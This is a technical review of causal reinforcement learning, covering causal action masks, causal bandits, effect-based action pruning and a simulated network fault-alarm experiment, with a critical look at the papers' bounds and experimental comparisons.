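Their example is a driver who can reach several destinations from a crossroads but only one from a one-way street. The agent explores at random, counts which states follow each state, and uses the states with the highest scores as subgoals. For continuous environments, Yu and colleagues group similar next states together before counting.

They show that causal capacity is an upper bound on how much any action can reduce the uncertainty about the next state. In a deterministic maze the bound is exact, because the action removes all the uncertainty. In a noisy environment it can be far too high. If all four alarms are off, clearing one has no effect, but each may still come on by chance. Causal capacity is then 2.41 bits, all of which comes from noise.

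| Measure | What it catches that an ATE can miss | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | Changes in spread, and actions whose effects cancel on average | Sign and units |
| Empowerment | The same, plus influence that the agent has but does not use | Sign, units, and which variable moved unless a sensor selects it |
| Causal capacity | States with many possible futures, without a model of the actions | Sign, units, which variable moved, and whether the agent or chance moved it |

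These measures help show where an agent's choices matter, but an operator choosing between alarms still needs effect estimates with a sign and a unit.

### Why the largest effect may be the wrong place to act

Even a correct ranking of effects on the right goal can mislead. Suppose a link can run over radio or cable. Radio always works in dry weather and never in wet weather, while cable works 70 per cent of the time in either. It is wet half the time, and the agent cannot see the weather. An automatic selector with its own weather sensor normally chooses the route. On its "fine" setting, it always chooses radio in dry weather and cable in wet weather. On "coarse", it makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time.

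| Intervention | Chance that the link works |
|---|---|
| Set the selector to fine | 85% |
| Set the selector to coarse | 80% |
| Force the link onto cable | 70% |
| Force the link onto radio | 50% |

The route has an effect of 20 percentage points and the selector only 5, so a ranking by effect size puts the route first. But the best action is to set the selector to fine and leave the route alone, because forcing the route discards the selector's information about the weather. An effect size is the difference in results between two settings of one variable, whereas the agent has to find the setting with the best result across all the variables.

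In *Structural Causal Bandits*, Lee and Bareinboim study this problem for an agent that can set any combination of variables. They warn that two standard strategies, setting all the variables at once and trying every subset, can lead to suboptimal policies. In the radio example, an agent that always sets both the selector and the route can never do better than 70 per cent. An agent that tries every subset can find the best option, but it has to test nine options to do so.

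The causal graph can rule out some intervention sets in advance. A minimal intervention set contains no variable that the agent could leave out without losing anything. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) proves that a set is minimal if all its members are still ancestors of the reward after we remove every arrow into the set. Forcing the route removes the arrow from the selector, so the selector no longer affects the link. Setting the selector as well is therefore redundant, which leaves five options. Similarly, clearing A and then B one step later does no more to prevent the resulting C than clearing only B.

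Bareinboim and colleagues also describe possibly-optimal minimal intervention sets, the minimal sets that could be best in some environment with the same graph. Doing nothing is not one of them here, because it gives an average of the results for fine and coarse, which cannot be better than the better of the two. The four remaining options are the two settings of the selector and the two routes.

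The selector is valuable because the hidden weather affects both the route and the link. Without such a hidden variable, the agent could do no better than to set all the direct causes of the goal, since any other intervention would work only through those causes and produce some mixture of their settings. An operator who wants to prevent C at the next step would therefore clear B, C's only direct cause. Starting with the root cause, as Cai and colleagues' ranking does, makes more sense when the goal is to reduce the total number of alarms over time.

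The best place to act can also change when the agent loses an option. *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) considers graphs in which the agent cannot set some variables. Suppose someone has locked the selector on coarse. If the agent just removed the selector from its options, only the two routes would remain, and it would choose cable for a 70 per cent chance. Leaving everything alone is now better, with an 80 per cent chance.

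## Restricting the agent's choices with a causal mask

Cai and colleagues had their agent rule out every action that ranks low, rather than treat the ranking of variables as advice. Their simulated network has 900 actions, most of which achieve nothing at any given moment, so ruling them out should save a lot of trial and error. But it can also rule out the best action.

### Building the mask

Cai and colleagues define a causal policy as

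$$\pi_{\mathcal{G}}(\cdot \mid s) = M_s(\mathcal{G}) \circ \pi(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's ordinary policy, $M_s(\mathcal{G})$ is the causal mask, and $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask is a list with a 1 for each action the agent may take in state $s$ and a 0 for each action it may not. To build it, the agent uses the ranking described earlier. It removes inactive alarms from the causal graph $\mathcal{G}$, puts the rest in causal order and keeps the first $K$. Actions on those $K$ alarms get a 1, and all others get a 0.

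Suppose that A is off in the four-alarm network and B, C and D are on. What remains of the graph is an arrow from B to C, with D on its own. If the order is B, D, C and $K = 2$, the agent may clear B or D:

| Action | Policy | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clear C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The masked probabilities add up to only 0.5, so the agent has to divide them by their sum before it can choose. Cai and colleagues' formula omits this step. Programs usually do it through the logits, the raw scores a neural network gives the actions before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which sets the logit of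 each masked action to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those actions a probability of zero and makes the probabilities of the others add up to 1.

Renormalising also affects what the agent learns. If the agent clears B and the result is better than expected, an update that uses the renormalised probabilities raises B's logit in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, lowers D's by the same amount and leaves A's and C's unchanged. If the program applies the mask only when choosing, the update raises B's logit in proportion to 0.7 and lowers A's by 0.1, C's by 0.4 and D's by 0.2. The agent then becomes less inclined to clear C without ever having tried it. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that the renormalised update is a valid policy gradient. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found that agents trained on a full real-time strategy game did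 clearly worse when the update ignored the mask.

The ordering step leaves two details open. B, C, D is also a valid causal order, and with $K = 2$ it would allow the agent to clear B or C. Cai and colleagues give no rule for such ties, but listing the alarms with no active cause first would make sense. Removing inactive alarms can also break a chain. If A and C are on but B is off, removing B leaves A and C unconnected, so C could come first even though A is its ancestor. Ordering the full graph before removing the inactive alarms would prevent this.

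### Invalid actions and unpromising actions

The mask removes "clear A" because A is already off, which an agent can see without a causal graph. It also removes "clear C" because C is a symptom of B, and that choice is a judgement about the best way to fix the network.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why removing invalid actions helps an agent learn. The paper calls an action valid if its preconditions hold and it is safe, even if it is a bad choice. In one of the test games, an agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. Early in training, it tries to descend in corridors, fails, and learns to try less often. Because one network handles every situation, the agent also becomes less likely to descend when it reaches a staircase.

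In a linear version of the model, with $n$ actions that start out equally likely, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability of the valid action after $T$ updates is at most

$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $K_T$ is the total suppression so far (unrelated to the $K$ of the causal mask). In the game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million.

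A mask prevents this because the agent never tries the invalid action. The same argument supports removing actions on inactive alarms, but not removing "clear C", which is valid.

An agent can also come to depend on its mask. In Zabounidis and colleagues' tests on Craftax with their largest network, a masked agent scored 45.6 and an unmasked one scored 43.9. When they removed the mask after training, the masked agent's score fell to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's agents still behaved usefully without the mask, so the severity of the problem seems to depend on the task. Zabounidis and colleagues largely solved it by also training the network to predict which actions were valid. The agent scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions as the mask.

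In the alarm task, the causal mask changes whenever the agent revises its graph. A revision can allow an action that the agent has rarely or never tried in that situation, so the policy's preference for that action may be close to arbitrary.

### When a correct graph removes the best action

Suppose C is a serious outage with a penalty of 5 for each step it is on, while B and D are warnings with a penalty of 1. With B, C and D on, clearing C avoids a penalty of 5 immediately. Clearing B avoids 1 immediately and lowers the chance of C at the next step from 0.7 to 0.1, which avoids an expected 0.6 × 5 = 3 more. That total of 4 is less than 5, so the agent should clear C first. The mask with $K = 2$ doesn't allow this, although every arrow in the graph is correct.

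In this example, C is the better choice whenever its weight is more than 2.5 times B's. Cai and colleagues' reward gives every alarm the same weight, so clearing the upstream alarm is usually better and their mask suits the task. The mask would suit a real network less well if some alarms mattered much more than others.

Stappert and colleagues found a similar pattern in a stock-control problem. A manager pays 1 per step for each item in storage and a penalty for each sale lost because the shelf is empty. A well-known rule is to order enough to bring the total of stock and incoming orders up to a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders close to the rule's suggestion, and another allowed only orders at least as large. These are the average costs when delivery times were random:

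| Penalty per lost sale | No mask | Orders close to the rule | Orders at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

The masks reduced costs by up to 5 per cent when lost sales were expensive, but raised costs by up to 16 per cent when lost sales were cheap. The rule is close to optimal only when lost sales are expensive. A restriction can have a much larger effect in other problems. In a task where a factory could switch off its machines only a limited number of times, an agent without a mask never learned to manage the factory's electricity use.

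### How many actions to keep, and how firmly

In the outage example, raising $K$ to 3 would allow the agent to clear C. A large $K$ tolerates more errors in the graph but removes fewer actions. With $K = 1$, the causal order alone determines the action, because the one remaining action has a probability of 1 under any policy. An agent could start with a large $K$ and lower it as the graph improves. A fixed $K$ is also awkward when the number of separate faults varies. If three unrelated root causes are active and $K = 2$, the mask removes the action for one of them for no causal reason.

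Cai and colleagues do not report the value of $K$ in the first version of their paper. They list an "ε-causal ratio" of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the learning algorithm, but do not explain it. It may be the share of steps on which the agent uses the mask, or the share on which the agent ignores it. The difference matters because an agent that never ignores the mask collects no new evidence about the actions the mask removes.

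A soft mask makes an action less likely without ruling it out. If the agent divides C's probability by 10 instead of setting it to zero, then after renormalising it will clear C on 7 per cent of such steps, B on 56 per cent and D on 37 per cent. A large enough penalty has almost the same effect as a hard mask. In one calculation, Zabounidis and colleagues subtract 20 from the logits of invalid actions, which divides their probabilities by about 500 million. This keeps the mathematics finite, but the agent will practically never explore those actions.

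*CAMEL* (2025) instead trains an agent both with and without its mask. A large language model suggests an action, and the mask limits the agent to a range around it. The method is for cases where the advice gives some indication of which actions are poor, but not the exact boundary between poor and acceptable ones. A partly learned causal graph has the same limitation. If an alarm agent ignored its mask on a tenth of its steps, it would clear C on 4 per cent of them. That probability is known, so the weighted estimators described earlier could use those steps to check the graph.

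*CausalGDP* (2026) applies gentler guidance to a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action over several steps. It uses a learned causal model to steer this refinement towards actions with beneficial effects, and the agent keeps updating the model as it acts.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a perfectly specified causal graph as a strong assumption, especially when conditions change between deployments. It found no real-world deployment of an online agent that explicitly uses causal graphs to learn more efficiently.

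### What the performance bounds guarantee

Cai and colleagues offer two theoretical results in support of the mask. Both compare an agent that uses a learned graph $\mathcal{G}$ with one that uses the true graph $\mathcal{G}^*$. Lemma 1 concerns the total variation distance between their policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. The lemma states that

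$$D_{TV}(\pi_{\mathcal{G}^*}, \pi_{\mathcal{G}}) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert M_s(\mathcal{G}) - M_s(\mathcal{G}^*) \rVert_1 + n_{\text{both}}\big)$$

The first term in the bracket counts the actions that only one of the masks allows, and $n_{\text{both}}$ counts those that both allow. The proof bounds each action's contribution to the sum. The contribution is zero if both masks remove the action and at most 1 otherwise, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore half the number of actions that at least one mask allows.

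If the learned graph is perfect, the first term is zero but the second is still $K$, so the bound is $K/2$. With $K = 2$ the bound is 1, the largest value the distance can take. An imperfect graph only makes the bound larger, so the lemma gives no information for any $K$ of 2 or more. With $K = 1$ and a perfect graph, the bound is 0.5, although the true distance is zero because both agents must take the same action.

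Theorem 3 extends this to the difference in value. The agent with the learned graph falls short of the agent with the true graph by at most

$$n_{\text{any}} \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $n_{\text{any}}$ is the number of actions that at least one mask allows, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up rewards over time, and the other from small differences between policies leading the agents into different states. Cai and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so the fraction equals 10,000 $R_{\max}$ and the bound for a perfect graph is 10,000 $K R_{\max}$.

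If rewards are never negative, every policy's value lies between zero and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) = 100 R_{\max}$. Any two policies therefore differ in value by at most $100 R_{\max}$, and the theorem's bound is at least 100 times larger than this obvious limit. The reward in the alarm simulation can be negative because it includes a penalty that grows with time. If it stays between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the obvious limit doubles to $200 R_{\max}$, which is still far below the theorem's bound.

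The lemma is so weak because it allows the two agents to have completely different preferences among the actions that both masks allow. We can get a more useful result by assuming that they share the same underlying policy $\pi$ and renormalise it. If the true mask allows the set of actions $U^*$ and the learned mask allows $U$, the distance is exactly

$$1 - \frac{\pi(U \cap U^*)}{\max\{\pi(U), \pi(U^*)\}}$$

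The distance is zero when the masks match. Suppose the true mask allows "clear B" and "clear D", but a wrong graph allows "clear C" and "clear D". With the probabilities in the table above, the distance is 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 0.67.

Even this version gives only a weak bound on value over a long horizon. The proof of Theorem 3 multiplies the average distance by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 20,000 $R_{\max}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The result is below the obvious limit of 100 $R_{\max}$ only if the average distance is below 0.005, so the two masks would have to agree almost everywhere.

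The theorem also uses the wrong policy for comparison. It measures the gap from a policy masked with the true graph, although Cai and colleagues' appendix describes it as the gap from the optimal policy. In the outage example, the masked policy cannot clear C, so an agent could match it and still do worse than an agent with no mask. The case for the mask therefore has to come from experiments.

### Scoring actions by how much they change the next state

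Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, build a mask without a graph of the state variables. Their method, Causal Effect Estimation (CEE), scores an action by how far the next state's distribution after that action differs from its average under the policy:

$$C^{\pi}(a \mid s) = D_{KL}\big(P(S' \mid s, a)\,\|\,P^{\pi}(S' \mid s)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\log \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P^{\pi}(s' \mid s)}\right]$$

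$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. It is hard to calculate here because the next state may be an image with thousands of pixels. Bayes' rule offers a way round this:

$$P^{\pi}(a \mid s, s') = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P^{\pi}(s' \mid s)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P^{\pi}(s' \mid s)} = \frac{P^{\pi}(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

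Putting the right-hand ratio into the score gives

$$C^{\pi}(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\log \frac{P^{\pi}(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The model now only has to predict which action led from $s$ to $s'$. This inverse dynamics model outputs a short list of action probabilities instead of a whole image.

For example, suppose A is on, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to clear it, and we look only at B. If B stays off, there is an 82 per cent chance that the agent cleared A. If B comes on, the chance is 11 per cent. B stays off 90 per cent of the time after A is cleared, so the score for clearing A is

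$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.82}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.11}{0.5} \approx 0.42 \text{ bits}$$

Leaving A alone scores 0.37 bits. The average of the two actions' scores is 0.40 bits. Seitzer and colleagues use this average, called causal action influence, and CEE splits it into a separate score for each action.

The score depends on the policy. If the agent clears A 90 per cent of the time, the score for clearing it falls to 0.03 bits and the score for leaving it alone rises to 1.38. A mask that removed low-scoring actions could therefore remove the action a good policy takes most often. Liu, Jin and colleagues mostly avoid this by training their model before the agent has learned the task. The score also doesn't account for reward, so a very bad action can score as highly as a very good one.

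### Grouping similar actions

Few actions have no effect, so CEE also looks for actions that have the same effect. In one of its test mazes, the agent has actuators around its body and moves in the combined direction of those it switches on. Six equally spaced actuators have 64 on–off combinations but produce only 19 different movements, because opposite actuators cancel out. CEE groups two actions together if the KL divergence between their next-state distributions is below 0.5. It can calculate this divergence from the inverse dynamics model too.

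Within each group, CEE divides each action's score by the group's total and keeps actions whose share exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 worked best in the tests. Because the shares add up to 1, at most one action per group can pass this threshold. Two identical actions would each have a share of at most 0.5, so the rule would remove both, even if they were the only way to reach the goal. The published formula also divides every score by a "temperature", which cancels out and so should have no effect. Changing the temperature did affect the results, so the code may use a different rule from the paper's.

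Liu, Jin and colleagues tested CEE on eight tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent moves between rooms and picks up objects. They compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that CEE builds on, and with versions that used only part of the method. A perfect score is close to 1:

| Task | PPO | Effect scores only | Groups, random choice within each | Groups and effect scores (CEE) |
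|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object next to another | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Four rooms, green ball | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Four rooms, grey key | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Four rooms, red ball | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Nine rooms, blue key | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On the other two tasks, all four methods scored within 0.01 of each other. Grouping accounts for nearly all of the improvement in final scores. Once the agent had groups, choosing an action from each group by its causal effect scored at most 0.01 higher than choosing one at random.

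On four Atari video games with 18 actions each, CEE scored 6 to 8 per cent more than No Prior Mask, an earlier method that keeps a default action from each group. In some games, scores varied between runs by nearly that much. Liu, Jin and colleagues did not test random choice within groups on Atari, so the results don't show whether the effect scores caused the improvement.

### Selecting the parts of an action that matter

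Some agents choose many numbers at once, such as a force for every joint of a robot or a dose of every available drug. In *Where to Intervene*, Zhang and Cai (2025) look for the smallest set of these numbers that, together with the state, predicts the reward and the next state just as accurately as the full set would. They call it the minimal sufficient action set.

Each time the agent acts, their method, knockoff sampling, draws a second action from the same policy in the same state and records it without carrying it out. Each component of this fake action has the same statistical pattern as the real one but cannot have affected anything. If the real component doesn't help a model predict the outcome any better than its fake copy does, the real component probably has no effect either.

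For component $j$, let $W_j$ be the importance of the real version minus that of the fake. Useless components are equally likely to have positive and negative values, so the number of large negative values indicates how many large positive ones arose by chance. The method keeps components with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest cut-off for which

$$\frac{\text{number of components with } W_j \leq -\tau}{\text{number of components with } W_j \geq \tau} \leq 0.1$$

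Because neighbouring steps are related, Zhang and Cai divide the data into batches whose steps are further apart in time. They repeat the selection in each batch and keep the components selected in at least half of them. The agent then ignores the other components when it updates its policy.

Statistical methods for finding fakes are usually difficult because the analyst has to guess how the real variables are distributed. In reinforcement learning, the distribution of the actions is known exactly because the agent's own policy generated them. Estimators that weight steps by the policy's probabilities also use this known distribution.

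Zhang and Cai prove that a modified false discovery rate stays below about 10 per cent, provided that the process is stationary and its dependence on the past fades quickly. The modified rate divides the number of useless components selected by the total number selected plus 10. If a method selected three real components and one useless one, the ordinary rate would be 25 per cent, but the modified rate would be 1/14, or 7 per cent. The theorem covers the selection within each batch but not the final vote.

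In practice, the selection was almost perfect. Zhang and Cai took three simulated robots and added 20 or 50 useless components to their actions. Using the first 4,000 steps, the method found every real component, and at most 1 per cent of its selections were false on average. These are the final rewards with 50 useless components, for PPO and for another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC):

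| Robot | Real components | Algorithm | All components | Selected components | Real components only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8 | PPO | 152 | 572 | 568 |
| Ant | 8 | SAC | −208 | 732 | 818 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | PPO | 620 | 1,932 | 2,131 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | SAC | 4,748 | 6,874 | 6,640 |
| Hopper | 3 | PPO | 703 | 1,711 | 1,737 |
| Hopper | 3 | SAC | 138 | 2,424 | 2,511 |

Selection took less than 20 seconds and recovered most or all of the lost performance. It also helped when the agent had already spent half its training on the full set of components. However, the added components had no effect, which makes them easier to reject than components with weak effects. Zhang and Cai acknowledge that the method may miss weak but essential actions, and that it selects only once. If it misses such an action, a hard mask would exclude that action permanently.

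Their other test used a simulator based on hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method selected intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and left out beta blockers and diuretics. Zhang and Cai count this as a success because the omitted drugs have no direct effect on the organ failure score that determines most of the reward. But they note that these drugs may affect the patient in other ways. By their definition, any component that affects the next state belongs in the set, so either the drugs had no such effect in the simulator or the method missed them.

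This kind of selection, like Interventional Boundary Discovery, would keep every action in an alarm network, so the agent would still need a causal graph or a reward estimate to choose between upstream and downstream alarms.

### Learning the value of each part separately

*Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses causal structure without removing any actions. Suppose a doctor chooses one of 14 doses of fluid and one of 14 doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Many of the 196 combinations will be rare in the records. If the two treatments act on different variables, the agent can learn about the 14 doses of each treatment separately.

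They model an action as an intervention, as Cai and colleagues do, but one action can set several variables at once. Lee and colleagues assume that the parts of an action, $a_1, \dots, a_K$, each set a different group of variables. The transition then splits into

$$P(s' \mid s, do(a)) = P(s'_{\text{rest}} \mid s, s'_1, \dots, s'_K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s'_k \mid s, do(a_k))$$

Here $s'_k$ is the group of variables that part $k$ sets, and $s'_{\text{rest}}$ contains the variables that no part sets directly, which can depend on all the parts together. Earlier methods required the whole problem, including the reward, to divide into independent pieces.

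For each part, the agent learns a value $Q_k(s, a_k)$ in an imagined version of the task where only that part intervenes and the other variables follow their usual dynamics. A small network $F$ then combines these values into an estimate for the whole action:

$$Q(s, a) \approx F\big(Q_1(s, a_1), \dots, Q_K(s, a_K)\big)$$

The agent also learns a model of each imagined task and uses it to generate extra training data.

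Choosing each part of an action separately can give a poor result when the effect of one part depends on another. Suppose two active alarms are each enough to cause an outage with a penalty of 5, and clearing either alarm adds a penalty of 1. The total penalty is 5 if the agent leaves both, 6 if it clears one and 2 if it clears both. An agent that starts by leaving both and changes one decision at a time to reduce the penalty will never clear either. Lee and colleagues prove that a version of their method for small, fully modelled problems always reaches a policy that no change to a single part can improve. This version reaches the best policy overall if the value is monotonic, meaning that a change to one part improves the whole action exactly when it improves that part's own value.

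They tested the practical version on a simulated object moved across a plane by separate forces along two axes. Each force was divided into 9 to 33 levels, giving 81 to 1,089 combinations. Most versions learned faster than an existing method that averages the two values. The best version combined the values with a simple linear network and stopped generating extra data once the agent performed well.

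The second test used hospital records from 177,877 patients with sepsis. The reward was 100 for each patient who left hospital and −100 for each who died. The doctors' decisions had an average reward of 87.75, which means about 94 per cent of the patients in the test data survived. Lee and colleagues compared their method with two others that learn from records, using between 25 and 196 dose combinations. At a given level of statistical reliability, their method's policies had the highest estimated rewards.

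Those estimates come from reweighting the doctors' past decisions, so no patient received the treatments the agent chose. The theory also doesn't directly cover this test, because the agent's input for each patient was 64 numbers produced by a neural network, and nothing ensured that fluids and blood-pressure drugs acted on different ones. Lee and colleagues list the need for cleanly separated state variables as a limitation, and say that medical experts would have to examine the results carefully.

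## The fault-alarm experiment

The bounds on the causal mask are too loose to show that it helps, so the case for it rests on an experiment. Cai and colleagues found no public benchmark that lets an agent act directly on state variables, so they built their own simulator, FaultAlarmRL, based on alarm data from a real wireless network. Agents that used the causal method cleared the alarms in fewer steps than agents without it, and they learned a fairly accurate causal graph. But the mask also keeps the agent from trying hundreds of useless actions, which could explain much of the improvement without any causal knowledge.

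### The simulated network

The network has 50 devices and 18 alarm types, which makes 900 device-alarm combinations. Each combination has one action that targets it and two numbers in the state, so the state has 1,800 dimensions. An episode lasts up to 100 steps.

Some alarms come on spontaneously, and others are triggered by earlier alarms. The simulator uses a topological Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of other events nearby. The number of new alarms of type $v$ on device $n$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean

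$$\lambda_v(n,t) = \mu_v + \sum_{v' \in \mathrm{Pa}(v)} \sum_{n'} \sum_{k=0}^{2} \alpha_{v',v,k}\, (\hat{A}^k)_{n',n}\, \kappa\, X_{n',v',t-1}$$

Here $\mu_v$ is the spontaneous rate and $X_{n',v',t-1}$ is the number of recent alarms of parent type $v'$ on device $n'$. The parameter $\alpha$ is the strength of the causal link, and $\kappa$ makes the influence fade with time. The matrix $\hat{A}^k$ describes which devices are $k$ connections apart, so an alarm can trigger others on its own device, on neighbouring devices and on their neighbours.

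The reward at step $t$ depends on $N_t$, the number of active alarms:

$$r_t = \frac{N_t - N_{t+1}}{N_t} - \frac{t}{100}$$

Suppose 50 alarms are on, no new ones appear, and the agent clears one per step. Over the episode, the first term adds up to 1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1 ≈ 4.5 and the time penalty to 12.75, so the total reward is about −8.3. An agent that clears nothing for 100 steps gets −50.5. The total reward therefore depends mostly on how soon the agent finishes.

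### How accurate the graph became

Cai and colleagues added their method to three standard learning algorithms: PPO; DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action; and D3QN, a later variant of DQN. They ran each version with four random seeds. The starting graph was either random or learned from 2,000 alarm observations by THP, the method for learning causes from alarm sequences.

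In these results, precision is the share of learned arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of true arrows that the method found:

| Graph | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 2,000 observations | 0.775 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| The same graph after Causal PPO | 0.854 | 0.830 | 0.841 |
| Random | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.188 |
| Random graph after Causal PPO | 0.847 | 0.834 | 0.840 |

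The DQN and D3QN versions ended between 0.830 and 0.839 from either start. The true graph has 94 arrows, so the first row corresponds to about 51 correct arrows and 15 false ones. After Causal PPO, there were about 78 correct arrows and 13 false ones, so most of the improvement came from finding missing arrows. F1 varied by only about 0.02 between seeds, so the rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

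Learning was also fast. Causal PPO reached an F1 of about 0.7 after 20 episodes, which is at most 2,000 steps.

The row for the random graph contains an error. It lists precision and recall as 0.130 and F1 as 0.188, but F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it would also be 0.130 if both were right. The precision is probably the wrong number. A random graph should have a precision of about 0.31, because 94 of the 306 possible arrows between different alarm types are correct. A recall of 0.130 and an F1 of 0.188 imply a precision of 0.34, which is close to that. The error doesn't affect the results after training.

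An F1 of 0.84 is less impressive for this graph than it would be for a sparse one. A graph with all 306 possible arrows would score 0.47, and one with every arrow allowed by a correct causal order would score 0.76. Drawing an arrow from every ancestor to each of its descendants, without any pruning, would score 0.85, slightly higher than the learned graphs.

F1 is also an indirect measure of what the agent needs, because the mask uses only the causal order. An alarm called HARD_BAD is an ancestor of all 17 other types and a direct cause of 16. If the learned graph lacked the arrow from HARD_BAD to one distant symptom, F1 would fall, but HARD_BAD would probably still come first in the order. A reversed arrow between two upstream alarms could damage the mask much more. It would be useful to know how many pairs of alarms the learned order gets right.

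### How well the agents cleared alarms

Cai and colleagues plot the policies' results as curves. With all three algorithms, the causal version reached a higher total reward in fewer episodes, needed fewer interventions to clear the network, and had far fewer alarms on average.

These measures overlap heavily. An agent that clears the network quickly takes fewer actions, incurs a smaller time penalty and leaves fewer alarms on. The three measures therefore amount to one finding, that the causal agents finished sooner.

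The simplest explanation is that the mask removes actions on alarms that are off. If 50 alarms are on, an agent that chooses uniformly from 900 actions picks an active alarm on only 5.6 per cent of steps. In 100 steps, it would clear about five of the original 50. An agent restricted to active alarms could clear all 50 in 50 steps, even if it chose among them at random. A trained PPO agent does better than random choice, but it has to learn which of its 900 actions match the active alarms, while the mask provides this information to the masked agent.

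The example command that DMIRLAB-Group provide with the code sets the size of the "causal action subsets" to 8. If this counts individual actions, the mask leaves the agent less than 1 per cent of the full set to choose from. The ordinary versions of PPO, DQN and D3QN had no mask, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of having fewer actions from that of knowing the causal order.

The PPO comparison is also flawed because the two versions updated their policies at different intervals. Cai and colleagues gave both the same network structure, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, but their listed settings have Causal PPO updating every 256 steps and ordinary PPO every 512. Both made 50 passes over the data at each update, so Causal PPO trained twice as much on the same amount of experience. This difference cannot explain the gains for DQN and D3QN, whose listed settings match apart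 from the causal part.

### How much the order could matter

Clearing upstream alarms first is worthwhile only if they trigger enough others. No link in the simulator is stronger than 0.0013. If every device has the same number of neighbours and $\kappa$ is at most 1, one HARD_BAD alarm would directly trigger at most 16 × 3 × 0.0013 = 0.06 others per unit of simulated time, even if all its links had the maximum strength. The 3 counts the three distances over which the alarm can spread.

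If each step lasts one time unit, the order in which alarms are cleared hardly matters. Clearing either HARD_BAD or a symptom removes one alarm, and clearing HARD_BAD also prevents about 0.06 more at the next step. The advantage of the causal agents would then come almost entirely from avoiding inactive alarms. If 50 units pass between actions, HARD_BAD could trigger up to three other alarms, and clearing it first would help considerably. Cai and colleagues list a "time range" of 50 but do not explain it.

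The agent learned the graph quickly, which suggests that the effects are larger than the one-unit reading allows. On that reading, clearing one alarm would change the expected number of alarms of any other type by at most 0.004. Two thousand steps contain about 110 interventions per alarm type, and spontaneous alarms alone would produce a standard error of about 0.015. The agent could not have found most of the true arrows from effects that small.

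Either more time passes between actions, or clearing an alarm does more than the printed equation shows. The equation leaves out the action's effect, so clearing an alarm might also remove other alarms it had triggered. If so, the task is much easier, because any other alarm that disappears after an action must be a descendant of the cleared one. Settling this requires checking the simulator's source code, since the published instructions describe only how to run it.

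### Whether interventions improved the graph

The agent had much more data than THP, so the rise from 0.638 to 0.841 might have happened even if acting on the network taught the agent no more than watching it. Cai and colleagues deliberately limited THP to 2,000 observations. The example command for training ordinary PPO runs for 2,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, so Causal PPO had up to 200,000 steps of experience if it trained for as long.

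*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* calls temporal order and the ability to act the two most powerful sources of information about causes, and notes that reinforcement learning has both. In FaultAlarmRL, temporal order may be enough, because the equations contain no hidden common causes and the alarms follow the type of model THP assumes.

The match between THP and the simulator gives the learned starting graph an advantage that it might not have on a real network. But that advantage cannot account for the final accuracy, because the agents did equally well from a random start. That result is the best evidence in the experiment that the updating procedure works, but it doesn't show how much the treatment effects contributed and how much came from fitting the transition model to more data.

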